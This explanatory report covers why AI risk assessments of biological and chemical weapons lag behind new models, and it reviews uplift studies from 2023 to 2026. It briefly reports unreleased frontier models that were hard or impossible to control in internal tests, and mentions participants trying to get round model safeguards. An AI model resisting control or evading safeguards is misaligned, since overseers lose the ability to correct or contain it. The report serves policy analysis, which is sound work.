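# Keeping policy assessments of AI risk up to date as capabilities change

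## What an AI risk assessment is and why it goes out of date

An AI risk assessment is a published judgement, meant to inform policy, of what AI systems can do and what risks follow. Scientific panels, government bodies, research institutes and AI companies all write them. Each one describes the models that existed while its authors were collecting evidence. Developers release new models every few months, so by the time an official reads the assessment, the strongest models on the market may be ones its authors never tested. The problem is most serious for risks that are severe and hard to study. The standard example is the help AI might give someone developing a biological or chemical weapon, because the possible harm is very large, and law and caution keep researchers from studying it directly.

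### Who writes assessments and who relies on them

The best-known assessment is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments set up after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, published in February. More than 100 experts guided the work, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no policy recommendations. The United Nations has its own panel of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. Its *Preliminary Report* appeared on 1 July 2026, days before the UN conference on AI governance in Geneva that it was meant to inform.

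Some governments also test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute does this in Britain, and a small division of the Commerce Department does it in the United States. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) gives the division's current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Independent evaluators such as SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, test models too, often before release and with access granted by the developer. Developers also assess their own products. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), written under Meta's safety framework, is a typical example. Its biological tests concern two outcomes: the spread of medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill, and of high-impact weapons to people of high skill.

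Companies and governments use AI risk assessments to make decisions. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with additional safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies had no definitive evidence that the models could help novices make biological weapons, but added the safeguards because they could not rule it out. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited its model GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July 2026. In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate biological risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the rules leave companies wide discretion over how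 they do this. Methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so regulators struggle to compare companies' results.

### What the tests measure

Most assessments concentrate on frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date. The basic tool is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several kinds of test used on GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model released in November 2026. The team asked the model difficult biology questions and compared its scores with those of PhD-level experts. They also gave it long practical tasks to carry out on its own, measured how often it refused hazardous requests, and had virologists question it by hand.

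A score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, reasoning settings and effort that testers use to get a model's best performance. Weak elicitation gives a score that is too low. An assessment can therefore go out of date even if nobody releases anything new. For example, Bengio and colleagues note reports that outside testers built extra software around certain models and drew out greater hacking ability than pre-release tests had measured.

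Capability is also different from uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with a baseline such as internet search alone. Researchers measure uplift by running an uplift trial, in which they give one group access to a model, withhold it from another, and compare the results. A model can outscore experts on written questions and still be of limited use to a beginner in a laboratory. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how models refuse biological requests, points to this gap between benchmark knowledge and real laboratory ability but acknowledges that AI may provide some uplift.

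Safeguards are measures that stop or limit misuse, such as refusals, filters and access checks. SecureBio tested the same underlying GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards fully on, partly off and entirely off. The model's scores on the biology questions exclude any question it refused, so they measure what the model knows. Policy readers will misjudge the risk if they take these scores as a measure of what an ordinary user can get out of the model.

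Safeguards can change without a new model. In SecureBio's tests, an early variant of an OpenAI model with its filters off refused only about 2% of requests on a hazardous task. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Safeguards can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows models from ten developers over a month. Most scores stayed flat, but the share of benign biology prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%. A developer can also discover that its safeguards were not active everywhere it thought they were. Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and downgraded the verdict of its February risk report.

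### From intention to harm

A person who intends to cause biological or chemical harm needs information, then materials and equipment, then the practical skill to do laboratory work, and then has to produce the agent and use it. General-purpose models help most directly with information. They increasingly help with skill as well, since they can troubleshoot laboratory procedures and supply some of the know-how that people usually pick up by practice. They do not provide regulated materials. Some of the experts cited by Bengio and colleagues argue that equipment, materials and complex procedures still hold novices back.

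A capability score is not a risk estimate, because a person has to get through several stages to cause harm. An assistant that doubles the chance of getting through one stage, and changes nothing else, at most doubles the chance of getting through all of them. If another stage is nearly impassable, the overall chance is still very small. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) accounts for this by basing its risk tiers on how capable a system is, how easily people can get it, and how bad the consequences could be. The same capability can therefore sit in different tiers in different settings. Experts disagree about whether the most help would go to beginners or to trained people, who would simply work faster.

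Besides chatbots and other general-purpose models, risk assessments need to cover biological design tools, which are specialised AI models trained on biological data, for example to design proteins. These tools have mostly been used by scientists, and their safeguards are far weaker. Bengio and colleagues cite one survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so anyone could download them. General-purpose AI agents can now operate specialised tools for a user who writes in plain English. Evaluators usually test one tool at a time, so they can miss what a chatbot and a design tool make possible together.

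### The stages of a report

Assessors start by gathering evidence. They search the published literature, collect developers' documents and wait for trials that are still running. Much of this material is already old, because each study had to go through design, ethics approval, analysis and publication.

The next step is testing, if the assessment includes any. An evaluator with early access can finish before the model is released. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, after 18 days. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published a summary on 2 December. A trial with human participants cannot be completed as quickly, because people have to be recruited, trained and given time to do the work.

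The authors stop admitting new material after the coverage date, the last day whose models and evidence they claim to cover. Bengio and colleagues, for example, drew on evidence published before December 2025. Drafting and review follow. For the international report, outside specialists read early drafts, and then an advisory panel of government nominees, a group of senior scientists, and representatives of industry and civil society read the combined text. An assessment of weapons risks may also need a security review, in which officials or specialists look for details that could help an attacker or that come from classified sources. The authors then have to remove those details or make them more general.

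Governments do not always publish their assessments. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed reports that the administration had told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The body had stopped publishing its research by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The rules for testing are also hard to see. A US order asks companies to show the government powerful models before release, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August. The White House had not released the resulting framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and later declined to hand over key documents about it, according to The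 Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Officials may still use unpublished assessments, but outsiders cannot tell which models they cover or how old they are.

The last stage is use, which can go on for years. The invented timeline below follows one assessment from a model's release to a decision.

| Date | Stage | Event | Time since release of Model A |
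|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January, year 1 | | A developer releases Model A | 0 |
| 1 March | Gathering evidence | A university starts an uplift trial with Model A | under 2 months |
| 15 September | Gathering evidence | The university publishes the trial | 8 months |
| 30 September | Testing | The assessment's authors finish their own tests of Model A; coverage date | under 9 months |
| 20 October | Drafting | The developer releases Model B, a successor | 9 months |
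| 15 November | Review | Expert and security review begin | 10 months |
| 1 February, year 2 | Publication | The assessment appears | nearly 13 months |
| 1 March | | The developer releases Model C | nearly 14 months |
| 1 June | Use | A ministry cites the assessment in a decision | nearly 17 months |

Nobody in this example is slow or careless, but the trial and its publication take six and a half months, drafting and review take four, and another four months pass before the finished document is used in a decision. In June, a reader who goes by the date on the cover will think the evidence is four months old, but the coverage date was eight months earlier, and the model at the centre of the evidence has had two successors. Real assessments have the same problem. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too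 fast for a single annual report, and published an update between editions.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers with limited or ageing evidence face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments that act early risk introducing ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applied the dilemma to loss of control over AI systems, where waiting until the risk is clear might leave too little time to prepare.

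People disagree about how to resolve this dilemma. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns against setting the standard of proof too high. It points to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for "evidence-based policy" delayed regulation and protected industry. The paper proposes first adopting rules that make risks easier to identify and study. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which addresses the dilemma for state lawmakers, also treats policy as a way to expand the evidence base.

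Another argument for acting early, from *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), is that when a harm can spread exponentially, the losses from delay multiply, while the losses from an early precaution, such as extra guardrails after interim test results, often only add up. If that is right, the case for early action is stronger for contagious disease than for chemical weapons, which do not spread from person to person. The case still depends on AI making an attack more likely, which is in doubt.

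Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable for severe harms. DeepMind therefore takes a middle position, working on some risks now and deferring others until more is known about the capabilities behind them. Deferral is reasonable if capabilities grow fairly smoothly, and DeepMind thinks they usually do as long as the inputs to AI development grow continuously. However, the first edition of the international report gave possible "sudden leaps" in capability as a reason not to wait, in a passage that the California report quotes.

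An out-of-date assessment makes any of these strategies harder to follow. Someone who defers a risk has to notice when the relevant capability arrives, and they will not learn this from a report on last year's models. Old assessments also tend to understate what models can do. Newer models are usually more capable, so an old finding that models could not do something is more likely to be wrong today than an old finding that they could. But an old report can overstate the help users receive if safeguards, such as filters, have since become stricter.

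### Why evidence would be scarce even without delay

Even an assessment published the day after its coverage date would have little direct evidence on biological and chemical weapons, because a study of how well people make a weapon with AI help would come uncomfortably close to weapons development. Researchers who ran such a study or published its results might inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some findings are also "information hazards", meaning they may do harm just because others can read them. For example, a precise account of where a model helped most would be useful to attackers as well as regulators.

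Researchers cannot lawfully test how much AI helps people make a chemical or biological weapon, so they measure how much it helps with harmless substitutes, such as synthesising a pharmaceutical or culturing low-risk bacteria. The skills overlap, but researchers have to judge how far the results carry over to weapons. Developers add private tests that come closer to the real concern. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* combines public question sets with private evaluations, some of which use deliberate stand-ins for harmful agents. Keeping such tests private is sensible, but when a successor model appears, outsiders can rerun only the public question sets on it.

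Coverage is uneven as well. Evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones, and developers report their results in varying detail or withhold them. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether existing evaluations overstate or understate the risk. Intelligence on whether states are using AI in weapons work could help settle the question, but much of it is classified. Public assessments cannot cite it, and some officials who read them will know things that the writers do not.

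## How far published evidence lags behind current models

Much of the evidence in AI risk assessments comes from published studies, most of which tested models that had been on the market for a year or more by the time the results came out. In 2026 several researchers measured this delay by looking up the release dates of the models named in large numbers of papers. Assessors can use these results to estimate roughly how old their evidence is likely to be, and the pace of model releases to estimate roughly how often a newer model will come out before their assessment does.

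### How old the tested models are

Model age is the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, measured it for 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that compared language models with each other or with another standard, such as human performance. Where a paper tested several models, Gabashvili counted only the newest, so the figures, if anything, understate the age of the models tested. The median model age was 474 days, or nearly 16 months. In a quarter of the publications, the newest model tested was at least about two years old.

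The median age of the models tested rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell to 531 in 2026. The 2023 figure is low partly because many of the models had come out only in late 2022. Despite the small improvement in 2026, the number of very late papers grew. The most dated tenth of publications tested models at least 996 days old in 2025 and at least 1,295 days old in 2026.

For 1,809 of the publications, Gabashvili could also identify a successor, meaning a newer model from the same developer. The successor came out before the publication in 91% of these cases. The share was 69% for publications from 2023 and 97% for those from 2026. A successor is not necessarily better at the task studied, and the older model may still be on sale.

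Gabashvili's sample is weighted towards health, which accounts for about three quarters of it. Nearly all the records up to 2024 come from earlier literature reviews and nearly all those from 2026 come from new searches, so some of the change between years may reflect how Gabashvili found the papers. But other counts are similar. Gabashvili cites a study by Kim and colleagues of 5,343 medical papers, in which newer releases were available for 94% of papers and the median model age was 14.2 months, the same as for the health papers in Gabashvili's own sample.

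A smaller audit, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), covers 40 records and finds a median lag of 281 days, with a range of 11 to 939 days. The auditors hand-picked the records, so the median is not an estimate for the whole field. Only 7 of the 40 records identified the exact model version, and few linked their results to a successor model.

A delay of the same length also matters more than it used to, because scientists move on from each model sooner. Gabashvili cites work by Trišović on 62 language models and more than 108,000 papers that cite them. The time it took for scientific use of a model to peak fell by 27% with each later release year.

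### Where the delay comes from

Slow peer review is the obvious suspect. To check, Gabashvili took 545 journal articles that gave the date on which the journal received the manuscript, and split model age into two parts:

model age at publication = model age at submission + time from submission to publication

The median delay was 299 days before submission and 137 days after it. In 77% of the articles, the delay was longer before submission than after. Of the 494 articles published after a successor model's release, 398 (80.6%) were received by the journal when the successor was already out.

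Faster peer review could therefore only partly reduce the lag. Gabashvili's counts imply that about 92% of the articles whose model has a known successor came out after that successor's release. If journals had published every manuscript on the day it arrived, the share would still have been 74%. The models in the most dated quarter of articles were on average 719 days older than those in the least dated quarter, and 606 days of that difference had already built up before submission.

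Peer review may account for somewhat more of the delay than these figures suggest. The date of receipt is recorded by the journal that eventually published the article, so months lost to rejection by other journals count as time before submission. Only about a third of the journal articles in the sample gave a usable date. Gabashvili's data also cannot separate the different parts of the period before submission, such as a late decision about which model to test, ethics approval, the experiment itself and the writing.

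Preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review, tend to cover newer models. Their median model age was 218 days at posting, compared with 299 days for journal articles at submission. After adjusting for the year and for how the papers were found, Gabashvili estimated an average difference of 109 days. Part of this difference may reflect which researchers post preprints, since the comparison is between different papers rather than two versions of the same one. The difference also disappeared in a more heavily adjusted analysis. Even a new preprint may be about old models. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* lists three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 whose newest models were between 455 and 722 days old.

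Randomised trials are the closest in design to uplift trials, and they seem to be the slowest kind of study. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, mapped 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The median randomised trial was about a model released 21 months earlier, compared with 3 months for the median preprint. Across all study types, the average time from the release of the newest model named to publication grew from about 4 months to 18. It would have reached almost 33 months if researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of models, so switching to newer ones offset a little over half of the increase.

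Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the longer lag of randomised trials to the choice of model rather than the length of trials. They report that 62% of the randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still under development, trials were no further behind than other studies. If they are right, research teams can fix the problem by choosing a newer model.

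This conclusion is uncertain, partly because only 22 randomised trials tested a model family still under development. The sorting also doesn't separate teams that chose an old model from teams whose model was discontinued during the trial. A team that began a trial with ChatGPT in early 2023 was using a current model, but if the trial took two years, it is counted among the studies of discontinued models. The length of trials may therefore matter more than Bin Tareaf and colleagues allow.

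### Distance from the frontier

Age in days is a crude measure, since models can improve a lot or a little in a year. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) instead measured the difference in ability, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research organisation Epoch AI produces this index by combining many test results into a single score for each model. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130.

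Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. A language model sorted the 112,303 results and found 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law, coding or education. For 12,668 of these, they could compare the strongest model in the paper with the strongest model publicly available when the tests were run. The median gap was 10.45 points, or about ten months of progress, since the best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period. Publication delays should not add to this gap, because the comparison is with the models available at the time of testing.

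For the 746 papers that state when the tests took place, however, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. Gringras and Salahshoor could search the full text of 4,757 papers for a test date, and just 18.4% gave one. For the rest, they assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication.

The result depends heavily on that assumption, because the best available model keeps improving. If researchers ran their tests a year before publication but the audit dates the tests to six months before, it compares their model with rivals that did not yet exist. When Gringras and Salahshoor assumed no delay between testing and publication, the median gap was 14.84 points. With a delay of 365 days, it was 3.83, close to the figure for papers with stated dates. This may mean that the true delay is often closer to a year than six months, and that the estimate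 of 10.45 is too high.

The other possibility is that researchers who report their test dates differ from those who don't. They may also be more careful about which model they use. Reporting varies by field too, with 28% of medical papers giving a date compared with 5% of coding papers. The audit does not show how much of the difference comes from the assumed dates and how much from the type of paper. The typical paper trails the frontier even on the day of testing, but the size of the gap is uncertain by a factor of about four.

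Many papers don't specify which version of ChatGPT they tested. The audit assumes it was GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early and weak model, which also widens the estimated gap. If these papers had all tested the strongest model that ChatGPT offered at the time, the median gap would be 2.21 points. Excluding them gives a median gap of 7.49 points.

Some of the gap exists because researchers tested a weaker model when a stronger one was already available. In 4,014 papers, the developer had released a better model in the same family within 90 days of the one tested, and it was available at the time of testing. Most of these papers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was available. Cost and access are plausible reasons, but Gringras and Salahshoor did not test them.

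Readers often cannot see any of this from a paper's abstract. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of about the models tested, and that this share is growing. They corrected the estimate using 231 papers that two people coded by hand, and its margin of error runs from 47% to 58%. Papers also give few details of elicitation. Among those on models with an optional reasoning mode, only about a fifth reported anywhere in the full text whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, to fix this. Until such reporting is normal, anyone who writes an assessment from abstracts will collect many claims about "AI" that are based on a single product from two years earlier, tested with unknown settings.

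### What this means for assessments of weapons risk

These samples are mostly medical, and the rest cover fields such as education, law and software. None focuses on weapons risk, so evidence on biological and chemical risk could be more or less up to date. Results from pre-release tests such as SecureBio's are published within weeks, much faster than any journal article. Uplift trials are slower and are probably more like the medical trials that ran 21 months behind.

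An assessment that relies on journal articles adds its own publication delay to theirs. Suppose an assessment is published nine weeks after its coverage date and relies on a typical article from Gabashvili's sample that came out on that date. The newest model in the article is then 537 days old, or about 18 months, when the assessment is published.

A finding about an older model can still be true, as Gringras and Salahshoor point out. If a trial showed that a certain model did not help beginners in the laboratory, that remains true of that model, used in that way, but it would be a mistake to apply the result to later models without checking. Gringras and Salahshoor's audit found no clear difference in strength between the models tested in papers with negative conclusions about AI and those tested in papers with positive ones. The audit did not rerun any experiments, so it does not show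 whether the negative findings would hold for stronger models.

Rerunning published tests is the only way to find out whether their results hold for current models, and this gets harder with time because developers withdraw old models. After that, nobody can repeat the original test or compare old and new models side by side. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examines this problem using model names in PubMed abstracts from January 2022 to July 2026.

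### The chance that a newer model appears before publication

Even an assessment whose evidence is fully current on its coverage date can be out of date by the time it is published. A simple calculation shows how likely this is, using the average time between a developer's releases and the time from the coverage date to publication.

The estimate assumes one new model every six weeks, based on Teran (2026) in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, who described OpenAI's GPT-5 family as having a "roughly six-week release cadence" in the spring of 2026. It also assumes a delay of nine weeks, which is about the minimum for the second *International AI Safety Report*. That report covers evidence published before December 2025 and came out in February 2026.

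Assume also that releases happen at random, with the same chance in any week. On average there will then be 9/6 = 1.5 releases in nine weeks. The chance of no release at all is e^(−1.5), or about 22%, so the chance of at least one is:

1 − e^(−9/6) ≈ 78%

If three developers each release a model every six weeks on average, at random and independently of each other, the average number of releases in nine weeks is 4.5 and the chance of at least one is about 99%. If releases came exactly six weeks apart instead, even a single developer would be certain to release a model in any nine-week period.

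Most new models will not change an assessment's conclusions. Suppose, for illustration, that one release in ten overturns a given conclusion. For one developer, the chance of this happening is 14% before publication and about 60% over a year, which includes between eight and nine releases. The table shows how the results change if each developer takes ten weeks between models instead of six.

| Assumed releases | Newer model before publication (9 weeks) | Conclusion overturned before publication | Conclusion overturned within a year |
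|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, every 6 weeks | 78% | 14% | 58% |
| One developer, every 10 weeks | 59% | 9% | 41% |
| Three developers, each every 6 weeks | 99% | 36% | 93% |
| Three developers, each every 10 weeks | 93% | 24% | 79% |

*All rows assume random, independent releases, one in ten of which overturns the conclusion. With strictly regular releases, the 58% in the first row becomes 60%.*

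The one-in-ten figure is the weakest part of this estimate because no data supports it. If one release in fifty overturned a conclusion, the chance that a developer releasing every six weeks would overturn it within a year would be 16%. If one in three did, the chance would be 94%. The rate is also higher for findings that models cannot do something than for findings that they can, and it is likely to change over time. Because improvements build on each other, a finding that models cannot do something may hold for several releases and then fail, so the fact that it has held so far is only weak evidence that it will keep holding.

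### Checking the assumptions against 2026 releases

The dates of major releases in 2026 show how realistic the other assumptions are. The two April dates in the table below come from Teran. *The AI Model the Government Pulled 3 Days After Launch* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the release of Claude Fable 5 in June. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) reported Anthropic's next versions on 2 September, and *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) covered OpenAI's launch the next day. The date for Google's model comes from *The Wire* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026).

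| Date in 2026 | Developer | Model | Days since the developer's previous model in this table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview (selected partners only) | |
| 23 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | |
| June, by the 21st | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 54 to 74 |
| 9 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | 77 |
| By 2 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | about 73 to 93 |
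| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 56 |
| 14 October | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 75 |

On this list, OpenAI released a new model about every ten weeks, and Anthropic's pace was similar, so six weeks was too short an interval for major models after April. But the list leaves out smaller and specialised models, and AI Forecast Ledger mentions another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, that was already on sale by mid-October. Counting every model would shorten the average interval.

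Assuming random timing has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too low. OpenAI's gaps were all between 56 and 77 days, much more even than chance would produce. At least one of OpenAI's releases in the table fell within 88% of the nine-week periods that began between 23 April and 16 November, compared with 78% in the original calculation and 59% for random releases every ten weeks. The two errors partly cancel out, so 78% is a fair but slightly low estimate for one developer.

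Releases by different developers are not independent either. According to The CODEW's *Four AI Models in 72 Hours* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all released models within three days in early September. Bunching leaves longer gaps between releases, which lowers the chance of one in any given nine weeks. Developers also move at different speeds. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out, Google's users were still waiting for its next top model, according to TechRadar's *Here's another few Flash models*. But with three developers these complications hardly matter. The longest gap in the table is at most 59 days, so every nine-week period from April to November included a major release. Anyone writing an assessment with a nine-week delay should expect at least one newer model to be out by the time it is published.

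### A scan that needed an addendum

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, encountered this lag in the spring of 2026. Every six months, it publishes a review of AI and the life sciences for policymakers. Each review combines published research, interviews with about 10 to 20 experts, and comments from a working group, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans*. NTI chose regular horizon scanning partly because new capabilities often appear in product launches and preprints before they reach peer-reviewed journals.

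Teran's Spring 2026 scan covers events and interviews up to 1 April, and NTI published it in May. A delay of one to two months is short for this field, but within 23 days of the coverage date, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology and drug discovery. Teran added a section on these models at the end of the scan.

The main text reports "steady, incremental progress" in biological tools, while the addendum has the heading "Step-Changes in Frontier LLM Capabilities". According to the addendum, GPT-5.5 beat its predecessor on two tests of biological data analysis, and Mythos Preview solved 30% of a set of bioinformatics problems that a panel of experts had failed to solve. At least one observation in the main text was also out of date. Some of the experts interviewed had noticed a pause in efforts to connect language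 models to outside biological tools, and thought OpenAI and Anthropic might be acting out of caution. But GPT-Rosalind came out on 16 April along with a plugin that links OpenAI's coding agent to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. OpenAI did restrict GPT-Rosalind to approved users, so the experts may have been right about the caution.

The April releases changed the account of what AI could do more than the overall judgement about risk. Teran reports that both companies put their models at about the same level of biological risk: meaningful help for people with some technical background, but not the equivalent of an expert's help with novel catastrophic weapons. The largest jump was in hacking ability, which is not the scan's subject. In a summary written after the scan, Teran still described the trends as continuing largely as expected.

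The addendum could bring the scan up to date only once. Between May and mid-November, OpenAI alone released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Teran could write about Claude Mythos Preview, despite its limited release, because Anthropic had announced it and published its own test results. Developers also have unannounced models, which do not appear in any of the figures above because model age, the Epoch index gap and the release rate all start from the date a model becomes available.

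Published evidence sometimes lags behind current models by a matter of weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August 2026 OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra but was holding it back because it could not rule out dangerous hacking abilities. An assessment finished that month could cover nothing more advanced than GPT-5.6.

Other models may never be released. In a report published that same month, Anthropic described a system called "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and producing data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks and that it had no plans to release it. The improvement was smaller than the earlier jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions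 it trains without intending to sell.

By November the gap seems to have grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

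Mills's sources are anonymous and don't say how large the gap is, but some of these models' capabilities are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

If companies keep their best models to themselves, public releases will slow down and assessments will look more up to date than they are. An official could read a report that covers every model on the market and still know little about the most capable systems. How much this matters depends on the risk. Someone who wants to make a weapon cannot get help from a model that only a company's staff can use, unless that person works there or steals the model. For the risk that AI systems escape human control, internal models may be the most important to assess. Outside assessors learn about such models only from the company's disclosures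 or the press, unless the developer grants early access, as OpenAI did to SecureBio.

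## How findings on AI help with biological and chemical weapons changed, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers repeatedly studied whether general-purpose models materially help people without specialist training to make a biological or chemical weapon. Studies in early 2024 found no clear benefit, but by August 2025 three leading developers had decided that they could not rule one out. In February 2026, two studies of the same generation of models produced results that look contradictory. With a model's help, beginners did far better on difficult biology problems on a computer, but they were no more likely to complete a series of laboratory tasks. The findings changed partly because the models improved, but the studies also differed in who took part, what participants had to do and what the researchers compared the model with.

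### Planning exercises in 2023 and 2024

The earliest work had no control group. Soice and colleagues (2023) gave chatbots to three small groups of students with no scientific training and asked them to seek help planning a biological attack. They concluded that language models would make biological agents capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues pointed out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that the exercise did not show how much the students could have found on the internet alone.

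The think tank RAND added that comparison in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, published in January 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 15 teams of three people play malicious groups planning an attack. The main comparison is between four teams that could use only the internet and eight that could also use one of two unnamed models from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. Experts in biology and security then scored its plan on a nine-point scale.

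Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The experts rated none of the plans satisfactory. The highest score went to an extra team skilled at getting round safeguards, but judging by its chat logs, the team seems to have succeeded by reading academic papers, with little help from the model. Its plan also did not go through the full scoring process, which had lowered the other teams' scores.

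Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time, but added that they had not measured how far beyond. RAND also concluded more broadly that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024) thought this broader conclusion might overstate the results, since the teams had only written plans.

In the same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger study of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants completed five written tasks on different stages of creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither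 gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although according to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else. OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift".

The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. These numbers are therefore not good evidence that GPT-4 helped experts more than students.

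Peppin and colleagues reviewed this evidence in December 2024 and judged that then-current models posed no immediate risk. They had little evidence to review, with only four exercises of this kind listed, and the newest model in any of them was Claude 3, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. They also considered OpenAI's own assessment that its o1 model could help experts plan to reproduce a known threat but could not enable non-experts to create one. But they wrote that dismissing the possibility of danger from later models would be irresponsible.

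### The safeguard decisions of 2025

Until 2025, a developer could argue that its models were safe because they did worse than biologists on written tests. That argument stopped working in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3. The model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory work in their own specialities. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that once models beat experts on most such tests, the tests alone are not enough to assess the risk.

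Over the next few months, three developers added safeguards without definitive proof of a risk, as Bengio and colleagues noted. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May under what it calls AI Safety Level 3, because the model had become more capable in areas relevant to weapons. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August with extra precautions, after failing to rule out that they could help people create biological weapons. Google DeepMind also added precautions when it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August, after deciding that the model's technical knowledge warranted them.

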